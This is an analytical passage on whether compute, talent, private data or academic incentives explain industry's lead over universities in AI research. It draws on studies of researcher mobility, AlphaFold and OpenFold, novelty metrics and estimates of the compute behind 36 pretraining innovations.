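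This complicates the idea that results simply move with people. When a professor leaves, the university also loses the researchers that professor would have trained, so its output could fall by more than the professor's own papers, even if its hardware stays the same. However, a shortage of founders does not necessarily mean a shortage of discoveries, and *Measurement in AI Policy* listed the effect on knowledge creation at these universities as a question for further study.

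Citation lists offer a rough check on whether universities lost the people who can do important work. According to CSET's *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*, papers written only by university authors have made up a stable majority of the 100 most-cited machine-learning papers since 2010. Academia's share is lower in Stanford HAI's lists of highly cited AI papers, but it shows no steady decline there either.

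Universities' share should have fallen on these lists as well if companies had hired nearly everyone who could write an influential paper, or if nobody could do important work without a large cluster. Both explanations are easier to defend for research on large models than for AI as a whole.

### When compute is the reason people move

Talent and compute can both explain industry's lead, because strong researchers may join a company to use its hardware. In that case, compute helps both directly and by attracting them. If they join for the salary instead, the same profits may pay for both the researchers and a large cluster, so compute and results rise together even if the cluster contributes little.

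The production function shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose that a company with 1% more compute than another also has *δ*% more skilled labour, and that nothing else differs. Its output will then be higher by about

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

percent, where *γ* is again the elasticity of output to compute. If *γ* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.2, the total is 0.44.

If researchers joined the company for its compute, the full effect of compute on the company's output is 0.44, and a study that compared equally talented teams would find only 0.30. If they joined for the pay, the effect is 0.30, and a study that ignored talent would overstate it by almost half. The figures for compute, staff and output would be the same in both cases, so no statistical adjustment to those figures alone could show why the researchers joined.

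The effect of compute on hiring belongs in an explanation of why companies overtook universities, but mostly not in a forecast of AI progress as a whole, because when one employer gains a researcher, another usually loses one. In this example, the effect of extra compute on the whole field would be closer to 0.30, unless the compute also drew new people into AI or moved researchers to places where they could do much better work.

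Akcigit and colleagues repeatedly describe the employers as rich in compute, and argue that the cost of data, hardware and cloud computing has shifted the advantage away from universities. But they did not measure how much compute any company or researcher had, so their study documents the role of pay much better than the role of compute.

Their most suggestive evidence is that after 2017, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other employers stayed at about 2.6%. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and its benefits grow with scale, so large clusters should have become more attractive around then.

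The categories are a poor guide to how much compute an employer had, though. An established company had to be at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to qualify at any point in the data. Google, founded in 1998, may have qualified only from 2018, so some of the increase could come from people who joined Google being counted in a different category. Departures to the two kinds of employer combined did rise, but salaries were rising as well.

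Pay and compute are also hard to separate because compute can raise pay. In the production function, an extra researcher adds more when each researcher has more compute. If *γ* were 0.2, ten times as much compute per researcher would make an extra researcher worth about 58% more to the company (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). The company could then afford a higher salary because of its compute, so someone who moved for the salary would have moved partly because of the compute. The 63% rise in movers' pay does not give an estimate of *γ*, because university salaries do not closely follow the value of research and companies also pay for skills unrelated to discovery.

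### Comparisons that could separate the two

Some AI academics go to banks or other employers that pay well but may have little hardware for AI research. A useful test would compare them with academics who joined companies with large clusters. If the two groups had the same record and received the same increase in pay, a difference in their later discoveries would point to the employer's resources. The Census data already contain pay and the employer's industry. A study would also need data on each employer's compute, a way to count unpublished discoveries, and a way to account for banks giving their staff different problems to work on.

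Another way to test the talent explanation is to study people who return from industry to universities. About 30% of the leavers in the Census data did not remain in industry over the next five years. Returners keep their skills but lose access to company hardware, so if their rate of important results fell sharply, talent alone could not explain what they had achieved in industry.

People who return to universities from companies lose more than GPUs. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, lists data sets, engineers, collaborators and technical problems among what companies provide. It would help to compare those who return to universities that have large clusters with those who return to universities that have very few GPUs. Some people go back because their company work went badly, so a study would also need data on why they left.

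Some professors have a second job in industry, so a study could compare the papers that the same professor wrote with and without company hardware. But professors may take their most promising ideas to whichever place has the resources, which would make the hardware look more useful than it was. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job in industry rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true share is probably higher because the data miss much consulting work.

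The ICLR decisions could also serve as a kind of lottery, since an acceptance sends some people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere to large companies. But acceptance moved only about 6 more authors in every 100 to the six companies. Even if working there doubled a person's chance of a landmark result, the accepted group's rate of such results would rise by only about 6%. An acceptance also brings attention and confidence, which could improve someone's later work wherever they went.

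Asking researchers why they changed jobs would be cheaper, and the questions could cover the offers they turned down. In the survey where researchers ranked talent above compute, they were asked what had made their projects succeed, not what would make them leave a university.

A comparison inside one company would remove more of these problems. Two similar researchers may have the same salary, data and publishing rules but different GPU allowances. If the allowances changed for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a late delivery of chips, the company could see whether the researcher with more hardware found more new methods. It would already have records of who used the hardware and which methods went into its models, including methods it never published.

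## Testing the explanations from data access and incentives

Companies also differ from universities in the data they hold and the work they reward. If private data explains their lead, the lead should be largest where a company has data nobody else can get and smaller where everyone uses the same data. If incentives explain it, academics should keep producing important work of a different kind from companies, even after they get more hardware.

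### Which landmarks needed private data

Besides the labelled collections that scientists build and share, developers use three main kinds of data. Anyone can gather public web text, although filtering billions of pages takes machines and engineers. Companies collect private user data, such as search queries and chatbot conversations, through their products. Paid human feedback consists of example answers and ratings from contractors, so a university with enough money can buy it too.

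| Landmark | Main training data | Who could get the data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs | Anyone, since academics had built and shared it |
| The Transformer (2017) | Standard collections of translated sentences | Anyone |
| GPT-3, an OpenAI language model (2020) | Filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia | Anyone could gather most of it, with a lot of work |
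| Vision Transformer, a Google image classifier (2020) | About 300 million labelled images, for its best results | Only Google |
| InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT (2022) | GPT-3's text, requests from OpenAI's users, and answers and rankings from about 40 contractors | Only OpenAI had the requests, but anyone could hire contractors |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample. Two of the five used data that outsiders could not get, though the private data may not have been essential to either. Within months of the Vision Transformer's release, researchers at Facebook got competitive results by training a similar model on ImageNet alone.

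InstructGPT shows how valuable a modest amount of human feedback can be. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some universities could train a model of the smaller size and pay 40 contractors, so cost did not obviously prevent them from doing similar work. However, OpenAI also had years of earlier experiments and could see from its product what people wanted to ask. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 rely less on human feedback because developers train them largely on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

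Most research that companies publish uses public data as well. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) examined 605 Google papers at four leading conferences from 2016 to 2020 and found that 77% used a public dataset. Among 635 Microsoft papers on vision and language from 2017 to 2020, 80% did, rising from 72% to 87% over the period. These figures probably understate the role of private data. A paper may test a model on public data after training it on private data, and companies may choose not to publish the work that depends most on their private data.

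In medicine, universities may have better access to private data than companies do. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that papers on healthcare AI written only by company researchers mentioned public datasets more often than academic or mixed papers did. A likely reason is that hospitals hold the patient records, and many hospitals belong to universities. This is only rough evidence, because a paper can mention a dataset without using it. If private data decides who leads, academics should do unusually well in medical AI, and counting the landmarks in that field would help test this.

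### Data as a reason for companies to do research

Ahmed and Wahed cite studies reporting that, over about three decades, large firms came to rely on universities for basic science and focused their own work on patents. AI is an exception to this trend.

*The rise of corporate science in AI* (Hartmann and Henkel, 2020) treats data as a strategic resource that helps to explain this exception. A summary of a thesis by Hartmann attributes part of the increase to data, which it calls a complementary asset, meaning something that makes another asset more valuable. For example, a shop with millions of customers can publish a better method for recommending products and still profit from it, because rivals who copy the method lack the shop's sales records.

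Hartmann and Henkel's evidence is a correlation, according to Yue, and it shows that firms have more compute as well as more data. The largest technology companies have plenty of both, so comparing them with universities cannot separate their effects.

A motive to do research also has different effects from an advantage in making discoveries. If data made AI research more profitable, companies would do more of it, and their share of landmarks would rise even if each of their projects was no more likely to succeed than a university's. Academia's share would fall even if academics made as many discoveries as before.

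### Protein structures, where the data were public

Protein structure prediction is a good test of the data explanation because the main training data were available to everyone. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. By 2020, the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held shapes that experimenters had determined over decades. That year, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a contest to predict structures not yet published, and won by a wide margin over academic groups that could use the same archive. A company can therefore take a large lead without private data.

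Its final training run was also small enough for many universities. DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature* describes about 11 days of training on 128 cores of TPU v3, a Google AI chip with two cores. Each chip has a peak speed of about 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% of peak the run took

$$64 \times 1.23 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 9.5 \times 10^{5} \approx 3 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

At the same efficiency, a typical academic in the 2024 survey, with four A100s, would need about ten weeks for the final run. The experiments that led to the final design must have used additional compute. If the final run used a tenth of the total, roughly the share that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would have taken nearly two years on those four chips. A university supercomputer could still have supplied that much compute, but few groups could have reserved so much for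 one project.

AlphaFold 2 also owed much to algorithmic innovations in its design, not just to a larger model. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* credits a better internal representation of the protein and knowledge that the developers built into the network. For example, the network did not have to learn from data that a protein is the same object when rotated.

Academic groups followed quickly. David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, after seeing DeepMind outline its method at the contest. According to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, RoseTTAFold processes three kinds of information in parallel: the amino acid sequence, the interactions between amino acids and the likely three-dimensional shape. It was much more accurate than most earlier methods but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Baker's group named limited hardware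 and differences in design as possible reasons.

OpenFold came closer by reproducing AlphaFold 2 itself. *OpenProteinSet* describes a training run on 44 A100s, which together have about 1.7 times the peak speed of the 64 chips DeepMind used. On 90 test cases from the next CASP contest, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 for accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

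However, OpenFold started from a published design. Its developers also used AlphaFold 2 to generate training examples from about 270,000 protein sequences, because repeating the whole process would have cost too much. OpenFold therefore shows that academics could match AlphaFold 2's result once they knew the method, but not that they could have found the method with the same hardware.

The replication still took a lot of work. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind did not release its training code or all the data it had prepared. The raw data were public, but OpenFold's developers needed alignments, which line up related proteins to show which parts change together. Computing enough of these takes millions of hours on ordinary processors, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*. The developers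 shared about five million alignments so other groups would not have to repeat the work. Groups with the same raw data can therefore still have unequal access to prepared data, and closing that gap takes compute and engineers.

DeepMind's remaining advantages were probably its unpublished experiments and the way it organised the work. The freedom to pursue one goal for years matters, but Baker's group had it too and had been developing the Rosetta tools, which RoseTTAFold extends, since the 1990s. Unlike most academic groups, DeepMind had a large team of machine-learning specialists building a single model. The *Nature* paper lists 34 authors, 19 of them as equal contributors, and this arrangement does little to help a doctoral student who needs a paper of their own.

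### What universities and companies reward

Universities hire and promote researchers largely for their publications. A young academic usually needs several papers as first author, and reviewers want each paper to contain something new. A researcher who spends months making another group's method run reliably on 500 chips may get no such paper from it. A company can pay and promote an engineer for that work if it improves a product.

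*Towards Industrial Convergence* compared about 9,250 papers that came with code to test whether academics had begun to work more like companies. It found that purely academic teams still behaved differently.

| | Academic-only | Mixed | Industry-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 79.5% | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| Papers that went from preprint to full publication | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |

Even the academic publication rate is low, so the records may be missing conference versions of many papers. Academics covered a wider range of topics, while company projects usually had better documentation. Among the most popular code projects, those with at least one company author averaged 29 main contributors, compared with 17 for academic ones. Mixed teams chose topics much as companies did, which suggests that academics change their priorities only when they work with a company.

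Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar difference in language research. High-profile company papers often dealt with engineering problems, such as splitting training across many chips, saving memory and keeping long runs stable. These topics were mostly missing from top academic papers. Universities may give too little credit for such work, but researchers also need access to a large cluster to study how training fails on one.

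Companies also have reasons to keep their work secret. Of 94 NeurIPS conference papers that presented new models, 69 came with code. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that all-academic teams released code about 81% of the time, compared with 49% for all-industry teams. With so few papers, the industry figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 80%. If the difference is real, academics may lack some of the practical knowledge behind company results even when they have enough chips.

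Yue offers a way to think about the trade-off between a company's resources and its goals. Each possible project *p* has a scientific value *S* and a value to the company *F*. The quality of the finished paper is

$$Y = f(S_{p^*}, R)$$

where *p\** is the project the researcher chooses and *R* is the resources available. At a university, the researcher picks the project with the highest *S*. A company offers more resources but steers the choice towards projects with a high *F*.

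Suppose a researcher has one idea worth 10 points to science and nothing to a company, and another worth 8 points to science and a lot to the company. At a university, the researcher pursues the first idea and produces 10 points. At the company, the researcher pursues the second, and if company resources raise the value of any project by half, it produces 12 points. But if the second idea were worth only 5 points to science, it would produce 7.5 at the company. Companies should therefore do best in areas where the ideas valuable to them are also valuable to science.

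Yue tested this on 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, comparing the papers each person wrote with the university to those they wrote with the company. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, while other papers averaged 38. Most of that gap came from differences between the researchers. For the same person, company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more citations, after adjusting for field. It was also associated with a 54% higher chance of a paper reaching the most-cited 5%.

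The same researchers wrote more about engineering and language processing with their company teams, and less about medicine, biochemistry and physics. This is good evidence that employers influence what people study. It is weaker evidence of which resource helped, because Yue measured a company's resources by how many other papers it published that year, which correlates with compute, data, colleagues and reputation. Researchers may also have saved their most promising ideas for the company.

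### Influential papers and unusual ones

If universities and companies reward different things, they should produce different kinds of papers. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Industry-only papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic-only ones to be among the most-cited 10%. Academic papers drew on more unusual combinations of sources, and in 2020 their median score on this measure was 2.8 times that of industry papers.

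Both differences shrank but remained when Liang and colleagues adjusted for field, team size, year, and the authors' seniority and citation records. Before the adjustments, industry papers had about 30% more citations after three years than academic ones. Afterwards they had about 20% more, assuming the study used natural logarithms. The gap in unusual combinations shrank by about a fifth.

Teams of academic and company researchers produced work similar to that of whichever side led them. Teams whose first and last authors worked at companies wrote highly cited but conventional papers, while those led by academics wrote more unusual papers with fewer citations. If resources alone determined the kind of work, we might expect academics with company partners to produce research more like that of companies. The leaders' training and goals seem to matter too, although academic leaders may also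 get less access to the partner's hardware.

The novelty score counts how often two journals or conferences appear together in papers' reference lists, then compares this with lists in which a computer has shuffled the references:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed pairings} - \text{expected pairings}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled counts}}$$

If a medical journal and an AI conference appear together 20 times, but shuffling would produce about 50 such pairings with a standard deviation of 10, then *z* is −3 and the pairing is unusual. A paper counts as novel if its least common pairings are rare enough.

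Such a score is higher for work that connects distant fields. One of Liang and colleagues' examples of a highly unusual paper applies a known type of neural network to chest X-rays. Their example of a highly cited paper introduced Adam, a method that researchers use to train a large share of today's neural networks. A paper on a new training method can change the whole field and still score low because it cites only familiar AI conferences. A median score 2.8 times as high also doesn't mean that academic papers contained 2.8 times as many new ideas.

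Another measure favours industry. Liang and colleagues calculated how often later papers cite a work without also citing its predecessors, which suggests that the work has replaced them. Industry papers scored 42% higher. Which sector appears more original therefore depends on the measure.

Studies also disagree about which sector gets more citations. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, academic-only papers received more citations than industry-only papers, while company code was more popular with programmers. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports that Hartmann and Henkel found no significant difference in quality between academic and corporate AI research. The samples cover different periods and kinds of paper, so companies' advantage in citations is less certain than the 74% suggests.

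### Academics' reliance on company models

Some academics avoid the cost of training a large model by studying one that a company has released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Universities can study large models this way, but the company has already chosen the design and the training data.

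Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite such models. They distinguished papers that use a model unchanged from papers that adapt it or build on it.

| Share of papers | 2018–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a model | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Use a model unchanged | 17.8% | 21.4% |

Among papers that used or extended a model, rather than only mentioning one, the share working with open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, fell from 95.8% to 91.8%. Most of these researchers can still study a model's inner workings, but a growing minority rely on models they can use only through a company's service.

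The type of support also matters. Papers whose authors had received cloud credits from a company were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve an open-weight model, and no more likely to extend one. Papers with donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to extend a model. One possible reason is that researchers can run any model on their own machines but can spend credits only with the company that issued them. The result for credits is fragile. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan used only papers with complete information on the authors' countries, it shrank to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance.

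Papers with a company author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to extend a model, even after adjustment for funding and the model's size. Trišović and Sivaloganathan think that company researchers may bring engineering knowledge that money and hardware don't replace, and they warn against treating compute as the only bottleneck. But the gap may instead exist because company researchers join projects that already plan to extend a model. It is also hard to tell from acknowledgements how much hardware a team used, so the adjustment for funding may leave out much of the difference in compute.

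### Whether a small budget shapes what academics want to study

People who favour the compute explanation can reply that the divide helps create the incentives. If academics have long had to choose questions that fit small budgets, their students may learn to value such questions and reviewers may come to expect them, until the preference looks like part of academic culture.

The timing gives this reply some support. Liang and colleagues report that academic papers were more unusual than company papers after 2010, around the time training costs began to rise steeply. Universities had been rewarding novelty long before that. However, companies also turned to deep learning in those years, so their papers may have become more conventional while academic papers stayed the same.

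The response to BERT suggests that both explanations are partly right. Many researchers took up large language models as soon as someone else had paid for the training, so lack of interest had not been keeping them away. But much of this work examined how BERT functioned or where it failed, which universities reward more than training a slightly better model.

The two explanations lead to different expectations when only one thing changes.

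| Change | If rewards shape the choice of questions | If compute shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Academics gain time on a large cluster | They run bigger versions of the studies they already do | They move to questions they could not afford before |
| A university starts to promote people for engineering and large-team work, with the same hardware | More of them do such work | Little changes |
| A research topic has always been cheap, as in much of theory | Academic papers are more unusual than company papers there too | The difference is small or absent |

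Researchers could check the last row using existing papers, by calculating the novelty gap separately for topics with cheap and expensive experiments and tracking how it changed as each topic's experiments became more expensive. A gap in the topics with cheap experiments would not prove that academic rewards were responsible, because companies might choose conventional questions there for commercial reasons.

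A better test would use the public computing programmes, comparing what teams just above and just below a cut-off chose to study next. This needs far fewer teams than a search for landmarks, because every team has a topic but hardly any produce a landmark. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 17% of academics trained language or vision models from scratch. To detect a rise to 27% with the same reliability as before, a study would need about

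$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.17 \times 0.83 + 0.27 \times 0.73)}{0.10^2} \approx 265$$

teams on each side, compared with about 1,130 to detect the difference in highly cited papers.

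## Separating the invention of a method from its use at scale

Few universities could afford to train Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, but these models contain methods from universities in Britain, Germany and the United States. To learn whether a shortage of compute keeps people from inventing methods, one has to look at how much compute the inventors of each method used, rather than how much it took to train the model that later used the method.

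### What 36 methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute needed to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Barnett identified the methods adopted in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors from their published descriptions, then traced each method to the paper that introduced it. A method therefore qualifies because a leading open-weight model used it, however little compute the original experiments used.

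For each paper, Barnett estimated how many operations all the reported experiments used and the combined peak speed of the hardware. One can calculate the operations in a training run from the model's size and the amount of data, or from the hardware and the running time, as for AlphaFold 2. Barnett added up the runs for every model in a paper, including versions that left out one feature to see how much it mattered. Some figures came from the papers' authors.

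Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors only had to show that a few training steps ran faster, not that the finished model was better. Among the other 27, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computing that chips provided per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on a typical innovation roughly doubled annually.

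Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more operations than were used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit set at the speed of eight H100s would also have allowed about half.

The hardware result covers only the 23 innovations with a known hardware speed, of which 13 fit. Most of the omitted innovations were large company projects. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, so nine of the omitted projects would have taken them at least seven months. If those nine count as out of reach and the other four as feasible, 17 of the 36 innovations fit, which is still about half.

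### Who invented them

The table uses the labels in Barnett's appendix, which marks each innovation as academic or industry and has no label for mixed teams. The medians for operations leave out innovations with negligible operations, and the medians for hardware leave out those with no hardware figure.

| | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations | 7 (19%) | 29 (81%) |
| Needed negligible operations | 1 | 8 |
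| Median FLOP of the others | 4 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^22 |
| Used no more than 10^21 FLOP, including the negligible ones | 6 | 12 |
| Median hardware speed, in H100s | 0.24 | 8 |

Academia produced 19% of the innovations, far above its share of recent notable models, which is close to zero. But nearly all of its innovations used little compute. Academics produced six of the 18 innovations that used no more than 10^21 FLOP and one of the 18 that used more. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time.

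The company innovations with a FLOP estimate are also about two years newer on average. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the age difference alone would mean they used about five times as much compute, which explains part of the more than 25-fold gap between the medians.

The next table lists the seven academic innovations and how long a university cluster of 1,100 H100s, about the size of Harvard's, would take to perform the same number of operations at 40% of peak speed.

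| Academic innovation | What it does | FLOP | Time on 1,100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation (2014) | Divides a GPU's work among groups of threads | Negligible | Negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9.0 × 10^18 | 21 seconds |
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts a model's parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 40 seconds |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 minutes |
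| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the central step of a Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 24 minutes |
| Ring Attention (2023) | Spreads a very long text across many chips | 9.7 × 10^20 | 37 minutes |
| Annealing on high-quality data (2024) | Finishes training on better text | 1.25 × 10^23 | 3.3 days |

The first six together used about 0.1% of the list's total operations. The cluster could perform the operations for all six in little more than an hour.

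The last entry is *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), written by a team from many universities, Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Its first author belonged to both the University of Washington and Apple. If "academic" means that no author works at a company, this paper doesn't count, and academia has at most six innovations (17%), none of which used more than 10^21 FLOP.

A looser rule, which credits academia with any innovation whose paper lists a university affiliation, raises its share to at least 11 of the 36 innovations (31%). Several papers on the industry side have university authors. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) showed how to halve the memory a large model needs when it runs, and its first author was at the University of Washington. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) had a first author at the University of California, Merced,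 and most of the others were at Microsoft. Even the Transformer paper lists one author under the University of Toronto, although he did the work at Google.

### Why the bill for the Transformer does not explain Google's lead

Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer instead compares all the words at once through a mechanism called attention, which lets a chip do much more of the work in parallel. Researchers at the University of Montreal had helped introduce attention in 2014, but they added it to the older kind of network.

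Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained their models at Google on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days, or about 302,000 seconds. They put the larger run at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which implies about 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s from each chip:

$$8 \times 302{,}000 \times 9.5 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{19}$$

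Barnett puts all the paper's experiments at 4 × 10^19. That seems low, because Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger version for two pairs of languages, and those runs alone come to 4.6 × 10^19 by their own count. The two counts probably differ because a count based on model size leaves out some of the work that a chip does. An error of two or three times makes little difference here. At Barnett's figure, the university cluster would need

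$$\frac{4 \times 10^{19}}{1{,}100 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 92 \text{ seconds}$$

The experiments couldn't run that fast in practice, because such small models can't keep 1,100 GPUs busy, but the figure shows how little of the cluster's capacity they would use. On four A100s, a typical academic's allowance in 2024, they would take about 22 hours.

Universities could also have paid for these runs at the time. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) that training the larger Transformer on rented cloud machines cost between $289 and $981. The compute cost of the published experiments therefore does not explain why Google, rather than a university, invented the Transformer.

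The training data were public, so private data doesn't explain it either. Google did have a translation service that would benefit from a better method, and experience with earlier systems. Training one of these older systems for English and French had taken 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, more than the Transformer would need. Google's team also worked in a way that universities seldom reward. Eight people contributed equally, and two of them spent much of their time rebuilding the shared code so that the others could test ideas faster.

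### FlashAttention and the help behind it

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster way to compute attention without changing the result. Standard methods write a large table of comparisons between words to the GPU's main memory and then read it back, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention works on small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, and recalculates some values later instead of storing them.

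In a test on one GPT-2 model, FlashAttention raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. Running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

FlashAttention came from universities. Four of its five authors, including the first and last, were at Stanford, and the fifth was at the University at Buffalo. Dao and colleagues ran their main training experiments on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, which is within reach of many academic groups.

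The 1,100-GPU cluster could perform Barnett's 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP in about 24 minutes. However, counting operations understates hardware use when chips spend time waiting, which is the problem FlashAttention addressed. Dao and colleagues report six GPT-2 training times, four of them for slower comparison methods, that total 56 days on the eight GPUs. If they ran all six in full, they used as many GPU-days as the cluster supplies in about ten hours, which is still a small part of its yearly capacity.

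The FlashAttention team had help from industry. It started from code Nvidia had published, and its acknowledgements list credits for Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and support from many companies, alongside public grants. FlashAttention shows that academics with modest hardware can invent something the largest developers adopt, but it doesn't show that the team could have done so without help from companies.

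### Methods that need many chips for a short time

Some innovations require little total computation but a very large machine. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) combined three ways to divide training among chips. They split individual layers within a server, placed different groups of layers on different servers, and ran several copies of the model on different data. To show that this worked for a model with a trillion parameters, they ran training steps on 3,072 A100s. They didn't have to complete the training, which they estimated would take about three months.

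A lab with eight GPUs could not do this experiment even with unlimited time, because the problem is how thousands of chips communicate. Of the nine innovations that used a negligible number of operations, six used hardware at least as fast as about eight H100s, and three of those six used the equivalent of 80 or more.

The first author of this paper was a Stanford researcher who did the work as an intern at Nvidia. Academics can also use a company's machines from outside the company. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, all at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the method in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) on large systems of Google's TPU chips. Barnett estimates their hardware at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about as fast as 400 H100s. Theirs is the only academic entry among the nine methods for training across many chips. For methods of this kind, access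 to hardware does seem to determine who can invent them.

### The experiments that papers leave out

Papers seldom mention every failed or exploratory run, so Barnett calls the estimates a lower bound on the compute that inventors used. The contribution note in the Transformer paper, for example, credits one author with testing "countless model variants". But the work may have required less compute than the estimates, since researchers with less compute might have managed with fewer or smaller experiments.

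Strubell and colleagues measured the compute used to develop one system for analysing the grammar of sentences, a project Strubell had led at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A single training run took 120 GPU-hours. Developing the system took 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much, across 4,789 jobs over roughly six months.

If developing the larger Transformer had taken 2,000 times the compute of its final training run, the cloud computing would have cost between $0.6 million and $2 million, which few university groups could have paid in 2017. The true multiple for Barnett's figures is probably much lower, because they already cover every model in a paper rather than a single run.

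Two university projects also give direct evidence of how much experimenting universities could do. The GPU-hours behind the Amherst project would have covered about 350 runs of the larger Transformer, though on slower chips. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a study of the Transformer itself from Charles University in Prague, reports experiments that took about four years of GPU time, enough for about 50 such runs. The gap between published and total compute makes the case for the Transformer less certain but doesn't reverse it.

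Half of the 36 innovations used no more than 10^21 FLOP in their published experiments. If counting the missing experiments made each total ten times higher, 14 would still fit under that limit. If it made them 2,000 times higher, only the nine that used a negligible number of operations would. The multiple of ten is close to the ratio of OpenAI's total spending on research compute to its spending on final training runs in 2024. Denain and Wu note that experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratio in operations could be smaller than the ratio in money.

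Failures by other teams matter too. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the field spends on average

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

for each success. If one idea in 100 had worked out as well as the Transformer, at the same cost per attempt, the price of a success would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about two and a half hours on the university cluster. A company that can try all 100 ideas is more likely to find the good one than a professor who can try three, even if both can afford every single attempt. Barnett's list contains only winners, so it can't show how large this advantage is.

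### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that works in a small test may not work in a large model, and developers want proof before they risk an expensive run on it. OpenAI had already published a method called fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text, when DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check it, about 140 times the operations used for FlashAttention. Barnett lists this check as a separate innovation, which slightly lowers academia's share.

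The need for large-scale tests limits the adoption of methods more than their invention. A university can publish its method and leave the large-scale test to a company that wants to use it. This fails only if the method looks useless at small scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how the benefit of a method changes with compute. It defines the gain *f(C)* so that the new method, trained with *C/f(C)* operations, performs as well as the old one trained with *C*. A gain of eight means the new method needs one eighth of the compute. If *f(C)* is the same at every budget, the method is scale-invariant. If it rises with *C*, those with more compute benefit more.

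In one set of experiments, researchers changed one component of a small Transformer at a time. Most changes brought less than a twofold gain. All the improvements together, including the Transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested a 21.7-fold gain.

The LSTM fell further behind as the models improved. To reach one level of performance it needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to the budgets of leading models in 2023:

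| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

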